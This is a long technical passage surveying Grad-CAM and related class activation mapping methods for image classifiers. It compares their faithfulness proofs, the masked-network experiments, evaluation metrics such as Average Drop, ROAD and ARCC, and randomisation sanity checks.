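Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, but that layer's grid is coarse. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that a 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 map must be enlarged so much that interpolation adds artefacts and obscures fine detail. Shallower layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but their filters respond to edges and textures, and standard CAM methods produce noisy maps there. They propose RefineCAM, which suppresses the noise by multiplying the detailed maps from shallow layers by the coarser maps from deep ones.

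Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that the choice of layer should depend on the target's size. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho Z$ cells of a grid with $Z$ positions. From a rough geometric argument, they expected a map to need a finer layer when the target occupies fewer than about four cells, which on a 7 by 7 grid is less than about 8% of the image. In their tests on photographs, adding a finer layer stopped improving two of the three localization measures once the target occupied somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the prediction.

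The benefit was largest for the pituitary tumours described earlier, which cover less than one cell of the deepest layer. With Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method, the hottest point fell inside the tumour on 7.3% of these slices with the 8 by 8 layer alone, and on 27.7% with a 30 by 30 layer added.

The choice of layer also interacts with the averaging, since finer layers apparently help only if the weights can vary across the grid. Across all the tumour slices, adding the finer layer raised this hit rate from 25.8% to 43.3% when each position had its own weight. With a related method that uses one weight per channel, the rate fell slightly, from 20.5% to 18.7%.

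The Shapley value doesn't determine which layer to use. Each layer has its own positions and its own head, so each defines a different game, and the axioms apply equally to all of these games.

### Rescaling each map to its own range

Rescaling makes the highlighted regions easy to see, whatever the size of the numbers. One alternative is a scale that means the same thing for every image, such as each position's share of the logit. In the earlier "dog" example, the four positions would get 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%. A weak prediction could have the same shares as a strong one, so the logit would have to appear beside the map. Another alternative is to use the same range for every class of an image, which would show that the strongest position for "cat" (2) is weaker than the strongest for "dog" (3).

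Subtracting the smallest value can do more harm than dividing by the largest. In the example with activations of 1 and 5, doing both changes Grad-CAM's entries from 0.5 and 2.5 to 0 and 1. The position whose entry was 0.5 is the only one that affects the score, but it now has a value of 0. Dividing alone would have given it 0.2.

Two of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues reviewed address the scale directly. ScoreCAM++ replaces this kind of rescaling with a function that separates large and small values more sharply, because its developers believe the rescaling can hide the difference between important and unimportant activations. CAPE treats the map as a set of probabilities, so that a region's contributions to different classes can be compared.

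### Four other ways to weight the feature maps

Most variants of Grad-CAM leave the last three steps more or less alone and change the weights. Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per channel but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to highlight all the relevant regions equally, because they found that Grad-CAM could leave parts of an object too pale. Their channel weight is

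$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_j a_j^k\, \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}\Bigr), \qquad a_j^k = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A_j^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y^c}{(\partial A_j^k)^2} + \sum_i A_i^k\, \dfrac{\partial^3 y^c}{(\partial A_j^k)^3}} .$$

The second and third derivatives describe how the gradient changes, so both are zero if the score is an affine function of the activations. The fraction is then undefined, so the formula requires a curved score, such as the exponential of the logit. Chattopadhay and colleagues note that Grad-CAM++ reduces to Grad-CAM when every $a_j^k$ is $1/Z$, but the ReLU on the gradients remains, so the two agree only if no gradient is negative. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* argues that the Grad-CAM++ weights are equivalent to Grad-CAM weights with the ReLU applied to each gradient before averaging.

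XGrad-CAM, from 2020, starts from axioms. Its developers wanted the map to satisfy two properties, sensitivity and conservation, the second of which resembles efficiency. Up to a constant that rescaling removes, the weight is an average of the gradients in which larger activations count for more:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_j \frac{A_j^k}{\sum_i A_i^k}\, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}.$$

In the example with activations of 1 and 5, the weight is $\frac{1}{6} \times 1 + \frac{5}{6} \times 0 = \frac{1}{6}$, and the map is 0.17 and 0.83. The entries now add up to the score of 1, but most of the credit still goes to the dummy player, because XGrad-CAM corrects each channel's total and then spreads it over the grid in proportion to the activations.

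The XGrad-CAM formula also assumes that activations aren't negative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to a layer with negative activations, where the sum in the denominator can be close to zero, and its maps put less heat on brain tumours than an evenly spread map would. They don't regard this as a fair test of XGrad-CAM on the ReLU networks it was designed for.

Score-CAM avoids gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the photograph, runs the masked photograph through the network, and bases the channel's weight on the resulting class score. This measures an actual change in the output rather than a slope, but it takes one forward pass per channel. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues timed it at about 7.5 seconds per image and Grad-CAM at 0.9. Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM also estimate what each channel contributes.

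With only one channel, any method that multiplies the channel by a single positive number gives the right position five times as much heat as the left, however it chooses that number.

LayerCAM does give each position its own weight, but drops the negative gradients:

$$L_j^c = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}\Bigr) A_j^k\Bigr).$$

LayerCAM gives the correct values for the example, 1 and 0, and can produce usable maps from shallower layers. But it ignores any channel that counts against the class. If a position has two channels with activations of 2 and gradients of 1 and −1, their effects on an affine score cancel, yet LayerCAM gives the position a value of 2. In the MRI tests, LayerCAM's maps barely changed when Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised the weights of the final classifier, so the maps may depend more on the image than on what the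 classifier learned.

### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, leaves out the averaging and keeps the signs of the gradients:

$$L_j^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_j^k}\, A_j^k .$$

A ReLU and rescaling usually follow for display, as in Grad-CAM. Despite the method's name, its grid is as coarse as Grad-CAM's, and only the weighting is finer.

Draelos and Carin proved that the map is faithful for one kind of network, in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer. This layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the logit is

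$$y^c = \sum_j \sum_k w_j^{k,c} A_j^k + b^c .$$

The gradient with respect to $A_j^k$ is the weight $w_j^{k,c}$. The HiResCAM value at position $j$ is therefore $\sum_k w_j^{k,c} A_j^k$, which is the amount that this position adds to the logit. Summing the whole map and adding the constant $b^c$ gives the logit. Draelos and Carin compare this to reading a regression model. If $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain a particular prediction. Grad-CAM first averages the weights over the positions in each channel, so it explains the prediction with weights that the network doesn't have.

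At the end of networks with GAP, which include ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, HiResCAM gives the same picture as CAM and Grad-CAM.

The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. If the score has leveled off, as in the earlier zero-gradient example, HiResCAM assigns zero importance to an activation that matters. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that was both class-specific and guaranteed to be faithful for every network. For sensitive uses, they recommended choosing a network that the proof covers.

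To compare the methods, they needed networks in which the maps differ, so they modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without GAP. They trained both on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and computed maps for the 1,449 validation images. They measured error as the distance between each map and the locations that the network used. The average distance for Grad-CAM on ResNet-34 ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, so Grad-CAM's averaging changed the map for every class, and for some much more than for others. The distance for HiResCAM was zero by definition, because the proof defines the locations used as the HiResCAM map itself.

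Grad-CAM's maps matched hand-drawn outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's did. Draelos and Carin measured the overlap between map and outline as the shared area divided by the combined area. The overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on ResNet-34, and 29.4% and 28.9% on DenseNet-121. Draelos and Carin argue against using this score to judge explanations.

Draelos and Carin showed online workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which was which, and collected 3,750 answers to three questions about them. For most classes, the workers more often rated the Grad-CAM map as bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, they rated Grad-CAM as more focused on the sofa in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on human preference, because the HiResCAM map is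 the accurate one in these networks.

Worked examples suggest that Grad-CAM maps spread out because averaging the gradients removes their differences between positions. A channel with a high average weight then contributes heat wherever it is active, which was much of the object in the photographs examined. In medical images, the same effect can highlight the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and heart for the same network and scan.

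### A network that cannot use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the averaging fault more directly in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They built networks in which part of the image has no effect on the score, so any heat there must be wrong.

Their theorem concerns a small network before training. It has one convolutional layer with $K$ filters and a ReLU, then max pooling, then one linear layer. All weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. The network therefore ignores the lower half of the image, apart from a small effect at the border. If $K$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position $j$ satisfies

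$$\mathbb{E}[L_j] \;\geq\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}}\, \sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{Z}\, \lVert m_j \rVert .$$

Here $Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of positions before and after pooling, and $\lVert m_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

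This result comes from two of the heuristic steps, the averaging and the ReLU. Averaging gives each channel a single weight, which also applies to the ignored half. In an untrained network, that weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so without the ReLU the expected value would be zero everywhere. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the expected value positive. The theorem shows that nothing in Grad-CAM prevents it from highlighting the ignored half, but it doesn't establish how strongly Grad-CAM would highlight that half in a trained network. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary of the work, calls the focus on initialization the main limitation of the analysis.

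They therefore also trained a realistic network. They took VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer so that the final feature maps had 14 by 14 positions, and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer, so only the top five rows could affect the classification. These five rows depend on much more than the top of the photograph. They traced the connections back to the pixels and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no effect.

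After training on ImageNet, the masked network was still a usable classifier, though somewhat less accurate than the same network without the mask. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 87.0% of the validation images, and its first guess was correct for 66.5%. Without the mask, these figures were 90.4% and 71.5%.

The researchers then made two sets of images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image has an animal in the unseen band and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. The join is visible, so for STACK-GEN they prompted an image generator for one animal stacked on top of another and cropped the results to put the lower animal mostly in the band.

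A map's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared values. For each method, the table shows the mean and standard deviation of the norm in the unseen band as a percentage of the norm over the whole image. The correct value is zero, and an evenly spread map would score about 49%.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 |
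| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted part of the unseen band, and all of those methods use a single weight per channel. They include Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, and Opti-CAM, which optimizes the channel weights for each image. Eigen-CAM, which computes the dominant pattern in the activations without using the class, did no better than an evenly spread map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test LayerCAM, but its formula implies that, like HiResCAM, it would leave the bottom nine rows of the grid blank because the gradients there are zero.

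The percentages somewhat overstate the error. A Grad-CAM map with a score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared heat in the band, compared with 24% for an even map. The images are also a hard case because each has an animal in the band that can activate the filters. Even so, a viewer could easily conclude from such a map that the network had used the lower animal.

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its map leaves out some pixels that the network uses. The gradients are zero for the bottom nine rows of the grid, so the enlarged map is blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no effect on the network's score. HiResCAM correctly assigns no contribution to the lower grid positions, but some of the pixels beneath them still affect the score through the convolutions that feed the top five rows.

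The fault also requires a head that treats positions differently. In a GAP network, every position in a channel has the same weight in the score, so no such mask is possible. ResNet pools before its linear layer, which removes the problem that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theorem describes, even though they defend the theorem's single linear layer as the dominant design since ResNet. The study therefore gives strong reason for caution about VGG-like networks and layers further from the output, but not about Grad-CAM at the last layer of a ResNet.

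### HiResCAM and Grad-CAM in 2026 comparisons

In the tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, HiResCAM did moderately better than Grad-CAM on most measures. On the brain scans, it put 2.02 times as much heat on the typical tumour as an even map would, compared with 1.65 for Grad-CAM, and its hottest point fell inside the tumour on 25.4% of the slices rather than 19.9%. On PASCAL VOC photographs, where the objects are much larger, the gap in heat was smaller (1.63 against 1.53). HiResCAM also had better average scores on two tests of faithfulness that remove or restore pixels. Grad-CAM did better only on overlap with the annotated boxes on PASCAL VOC (37.8% against 34.8%), which fits Draelos and Carin's observation that averaging spreads the heat over more of the object.

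These results come from EfficientNet, which ends in GAP. The two maps would be identical at the input to the pooling, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explained the output of the last convolution, which passes through a nonlinear function before it is pooled. Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't apply there, so HiResCAM's advantage is an empirical result that other networks may not share. On Cai's measure, HiResCAM was slightly worse than Grad-CAM at the last convolution of ResNet-50. The best localization at a single layer came from the method that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose, which keeps only the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients. That method discards much of the information that HiResCAM keeps, so accurate gradients and good localization are evidently different goals.

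Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, found practically no difference between the two kinds of map. They converted malicious programs into images and trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise 17 families of malware. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps differed by $4 \times 10^{-8}$ on average and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ at most, about the size of rounding errors. They used only Grad-CAM for the rest of the study.

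Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute the agreement between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to the small 7 by 7 grid. A better explanation is that their network applies GAP directly to the feature maps they explained. Two more layers with a ReLU between them follow the pooling, so the head as a whole isn't affine. But the score still depends on each channel only through its mean, so each channel's gradient is the same at every position, and the two methods must agree on a grid of any size. Without the pooling, they disagreed about which position mattered on a grid of only two.

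## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

Any heat on the lower part of the masked network's images was certainly wrong, because that part had no connection to the score. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows in advance which regions it used, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. In most tests, they hide parts of the photograph and measure how the class probability changes. In others, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes. Published comparisons of CAM methods rely heavily on the first kind of test, but some of the most popular metrics give excellent scores to maps that contain no information.

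### Hiding parts of the photograph

Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced two of the most common scores along with Grad-CAM++. Both start from a heatmap with values between 0 and 1, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Multiplying each pixel by its heat gives an explanation map, in which the hottest parts keep their brightness and the coldest turn black. If $p$ is the class probability for the full photograph and $o$ the probability for the explanation map, the scores are:

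- Average Drop: the percentage of the probability that is lost, $100 \times \max(0,\, p - o)/p$, averaged over many photographs. Lower is better. Cai's comparisons between layers, described earlier, used this measure.
- Increase in Confidence: the percentage of photographs for which $o$ is larger than $p$, as can happen when the background was distracting. Higher is better.

A third score, Average Drop in Deletion, measures the effect of hiding the hot parts instead. Each pixel is multiplied by one minus its heat, and the score is the average percentage fall from $p$ to the resulting probability $d$, with higher scores being better.

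Suppose one photograph has $p = 0.80$, $o = 0.60$ and $d = 0.20$, and another has $p = 0.50$, $o = 0.55$ and $d = 0.40$. The drops are 25% and 0%, so Average Drop is 12.5%. The probability rose for one of the two photographs, so Increase in Confidence is 50%. With the hot parts hidden, the drops are 75% and 20%, so Average Drop in Deletion is 47.5%.

Papers use the same names for different calculations. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) keeps only the hottest 15% of pixels before measuring the drop. Domeniconi and colleagues print a formula that divides by $o$ rather than $p$, which would turn the 25% above into 33%.

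Insertion and deletion curves use only the order of the pixels in the heatmap. A deletion curve tracks the class probability as pixels are removed from hottest to coldest, and an insertion curve tracks it as they are added in the same order. The score is the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

In all these tests, a photograph with parts blacked out looks unlike anything in the training set, so the probability may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the network has lost evidence. To reduce this problem, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, filled the removed parts from a blurred copy of the photograph.

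### Maps that win without explaining anything

A heatmap of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so $o = p$ and the Average Drop is zero, the best possible score. The heatmap should also get a nearly perfect Average Drop in Deletion, because hiding everything it highlights leaves a black picture.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of almost exactly this map. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner. They ran it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images alongside real methods. The table gives the VGG-16 results in percent. The last column is the map's average value, which measures how much of the photograph it reveals.

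| Method | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion (higher) | Average heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 | 100.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 11.12 | 19.56 | 15.65 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 8.82 | 36.60 | 26.33 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 | 20.27 |

Fake-CAM easily wins on the first two scores. Its Increase in Confidence is close to 50%, presumably because blacking out one corner pixel nudges the probability up about as often as down. The deletion score exposes it, but on insertion it still beats Grad-CAM. (That happened only on VGG-16. On the five other networks in the study, Grad-CAM had the better insertion score.)

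The problem also affects comparisons between real methods, because the class probability usually drops less when a map reveals more of the photograph. Chattopadhay and colleagues reported an Average Drop of 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and took this as a sign that their weighting fits the model better. But in Poppi and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM++ maps had an average heat of 44% and the Grad-CAM maps 22%. Some of the advantage probably comes from showing the network twice as much of the photograph, but not all of it can, because on VGG-16 Score-CAM had a lower drop than Grad-CAM++ with less heat.

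Cai relies on several of these scores and acknowledges that they can mislead, citing Fake-CAM as the example.

### Combined scores and ROAD

Poppi and colleagues' remedy was ADCC, which combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Complexity is the average heat. Coherency measures whether the method gives the same map again when it runs on the explanation map instead of the photograph, as a correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With all three as fractions, ADCC is their harmonic mean, after turning round the two for which lower is better:

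$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Average Drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any of its terms is. Fake-CAM's complexity of almost 1 makes one term almost zero, and its ADCC is 0.01%, compared with 53.5% for Grad-CAM and 81.7% for Score-CAM on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ greatly in Average Drop but have almost the same ADCC (75.3% and 75.9%).

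A method can still get a high ADCC without using the model. If it returns a map of 0.5 everywhere for every picture, its complexity is 0.5 and its coherency is essentially perfect. The explanation map is then the photograph at half brightness, which a classifier can often still recognise. If the Average Drop is 20%, ADCC is $3/(1 + 2 + 1.25) \approx 0.71$, higher than Grad-CAM's score on VGG-16.

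In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues compared real methods, including Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, with three uninformative maps on 1,000 random ImageNet images and four networks (ResNet-18, VGG-11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny). One map had a random number between 0 and 1 at each pixel. Another was 1 everywhere except for a single 0. The third was 0.5 everywhere except for one 0 and one 1, which keep the map from changing when software rescales it. This third map did about as well as the real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

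ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, gave low scores to all three. It removes pixels in two orders, once starting with the hottest and once with the coldest. If the map is right, removing the coldest pixels should do little harm and removing the hottest should do a lot. Domeniconi and colleagues removed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and averaged the differences:

$$\text{ROAD} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k}\bigl[f(\text{coldest } k \text{ removed}) - f(\text{hottest } k \text{ removed})\bigr],$$

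where $f$ is the class probability. Instead of blacking pixels out, ROAD fills them with a noisy blend of their surroundings, so the altered picture looks less artificial. In a random map, the hottest pixels are no more useful than the coldest, so the two terms roughly cancel.

Because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, it ignores how much heat each one has. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, which makes almost everything look hot, ROAD stayed at 0.71. They therefore propose ARCC, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of the Average Drop term:

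$$\text{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{Complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the same change to the map, ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. A half-strength map with a ROAD score of 0.01 would have an ARCC of about 0.03. The formula only works if the ROAD score is positive, but a map that ranks the pixels backwards can have a negative one.

### Shapes with a known answer

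Rejecting three silly maps is an easy test. To find out which score best identifies good maps, Domeniconi and colleagues made images for which they knew the right answer. They drew shapes from six classes (filled or empty circles, squares and triangles) on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape had a random colour, size, angle and position. All six classes used the same mix of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds didn't appear in training, so the background couldn't reveal the class. The four networks classified about 99% of the test images correctly. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore treated the shape's pixels as the true explanation.

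They computed maps with ten methods. Five belong to the CAM family (Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM), and the other five are LIME, DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP. They measured each map's quality by its cosine similarity to the true map, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with this quality.

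ARCC had the strongest correlation, and Average Drop had the weakest. Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time to see which ones matter to the network. ARCC and ROAD were about equal on this set, and Average Drop was again the weakest. Average Drop is one of the most widely used measures in the field, but these results are a reason not to base a claim about faithfulness on it alone.

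The evidence for ARCC itself is weaker. Its lead over ROAD appeared only on the shapes, many of which are very small, and ARCC rewards small maps through its complexity term. The true explanation is also not fully certain, because a network could recognise a square from one corner and ignore the rest, in which case a faithful map would highlight only that corner. All the CAM maps came from the shallowest stage of each network, and plain Grad-CAM wasn't among the ten methods, so the ranking of scores might differ for the last-layer maps that most people use. Domeniconi and colleagues also note that the shapes lack the variety of natural scenes.

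ARCC also varies a lot between images. On 1,000 ImageNet images, RefineCAM, which sharpens maps from shallow layers, raised the average ARCC for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-18 from 0.37 to 0.51, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. On Swin-Tiny, it lowered the average from 0.15 to 0.07.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network while keeping the photograph the same. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses that learning. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

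Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, which weakens the original paper's human studies because they used that method.

Passing the test rules out the worst case for Grad-CAM, a heatmap unrelated to the model, but it doesn't show that the heat is in the right place. In the earlier two-position example, the map depends on the weights but gives most of the heat to the position that has no effect.

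Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including SSIM, a standard index that compares two images patch by patch. By SSIM, scrambling the network changed Grad-CAM's maps about as much as it changed the maps of the two methods that failed.

Binder and colleagues went further and argued that the test can't rank methods at all. One of the factors in SSIM is

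$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so this factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The test therefore favours noisy methods.

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a region, the layers above can't use it. They randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that a lake's surface and an area of grass stayed irrelevant in the maps. The same reasoning applies to Grad-CAM, where a position gets no heat if every channel's activation there is zero, whatever the weights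 above it.

The results of the randomisation test also conflict with those of other tests. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test, but when Binder and colleagues hid parts of the photograph, it clearly beat several gradient methods that do better under randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images were built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label.

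A recent result shows why the ranking is hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, gave new random weights to ten layers in each of eight networks. In every network, Grad-CAM's maps changed less than those of four other methods. Grad-CAM may depend less on what the network learned, but three of the other methods produce noisy maps from pixel gradients, and noise alone would make those maps change more.

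The randomisation test also gives little protection against deliberate manipulation. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier papers that present attacks on saliency maps in general, and a small change to the "dog" example shows how an attack on Grad-CAM could work. Someone could add a third channel that has an activation of 8 at the bottom right for every photograph, give it a weight of 2, and subtract 4 from the constant term. The channel would add 4 to the logit and the new constant would remove it, so no prediction would change. But the Grad-CAM value at the bottom right would rise from 0 to 4, making it the hottest position. Randomising the weights would still change the map, so the altered network could pass the test.

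### Architecture, accuracy and model size

Average Drop can't distinguish a better map from a classifier that is better at recognising partly blackened photographs. In Poppi and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 42.9% on ResNet-18, 33.0% on ResNet-50 and 29.4% on ResNet-101, although the maps had about the same average heat on all three. Grad-CAM may work better on larger networks, or those networks may simply be less affected by the blackening.

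Studies from 2026 find that Grad-CAM heatmaps do not generally become more faithful as models become more accurate. In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. They saved 90 models at different stages of training, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. To measure faithfulness, they correlated the heat in each region with the change in the prediction when they removed that region. For Grad-CAM, this correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three architectures. The abstract reports that faithfulness improves with training in the two more complex networks, but that result comes from CRAFT, a different explanation method.

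Other properties of the Grad-CAM maps did change. As VGG16 and, to a lesser degree, ResNet50 became more accurate, their maps concentrated on smaller areas. The maps also became more sensitive to small changes in the photograph. VGG16 had the most sensitive maps and ConvNeXt-Tiny the least. Göller and colleagues also ran randomisation tests, and Grad-CAM's scores were at or near zero throughout, which is nominally excellent. They concluded, however, that these tests don't suit Grad-CAM.

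Cedro and Chlebus tested the effect of network size using 11 networks from three families, three sets of images and five explanation methods. They measured how well the heatmaps matched regions that people had outlined, so their results concern location rather than faithfulness. In 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes, the largest network scored significantly higher in only 11, and 48 showed no significant difference.

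One of their measures selects the hottest pixels, as many as the outlined region contains, and calculates the share that fall inside the region. A random map would score about the share of the image that the region covers. The table compares this chance level with Grad-CAM's scores on the smallest and largest networks of two families.

| Images | Chance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-201 |
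|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 25.8% | 25.3% | 22.1% | 32.3% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 36.8% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 36.8% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Size helped DenseNet only on the COVID-19 scans and ResNet only on the pets. Pretraining on ImageNet made about as much difference as size, raising ResNet-50's score on the pets from 37.3% to 45.8%.

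For collapsed lungs, the maps were hardly better than chance, although the networks in the table separated the scans reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.86 or 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). As with the brain tumours described earlier, the cause may be the coarse grid or cues outside the outlined region.

Cedro and Chlebus also tested two vision transformers, but those Grad-CAM results are harder to use because the maps came from a layer after the last self-attention step.

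Networks that perform equally well can have quite different maps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained six architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. When they retrained the same architecture ten times, the average correlation between its Grad-CAM maps was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some of this stability arose because they retrained only the layers on top of the pretrained feature maps, which they kept fixed. Correlations between maps from different architectures were low to moderate.

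This disagreement may have arisen because the networks used different evidence, rather than because of a flaw in Grad-CAM. The two VGG networks, which had unusual maps, also predicted authenticity almost entirely from image quality, unlike the other four. Still, it would be a mistake to treat one network's heatmap as the explanation of what people notice or of what another network does.

### Distance from a Shapley value

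None of these scores measures how far a heatmap is from Shapley values. A deletion or insertion curve removes or adds pixels in one order, whereas a Shapley value averages over all possible orders. Average Drop uses only one altered version of each image.

Suppose the players in the earlier two-player game are two regions, worth nothing alone and 2 together. Their Shapley values are 1 each, so a map that gives them 1.9 and 0.1 is wrong. Removing either region first drops the payoff from 2 to 0, and adding either one first leaves it at 0, so the deletion and insertion curves are the same for every map. With one region removed, a ROAD-style comparison also gives $0 - 0 = 0$ for every map, including the one with the exact Shapley values. Checking a Shapley claim therefore requires either a proof about the network's head or a direct calculation of the values.

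## The conditions under which CAM is an exact Shapley value

A Shapley value depends on the choice of game as well as on the network. For one natural game and one kind of head, CAM's scores equal the Shapley values up to a constant factor, and the proof is short.

### The position game

In Cai's game, the players are the positions of the feature maps, and each brings its activations in every channel. When a position is absent, zeros replace all its activations. The payoff $U(S)$ is the logit that the head computes from the positions in the coalition $S$. The layers before the feature maps run only once, on the whole photograph. (Jung and Oh, in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), made each channel a player instead, which is a different game.)

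If the head consists of GAP and a linear layer, the payoff is

$$U(S) = b^c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_k w_k^c A_j^k .$$

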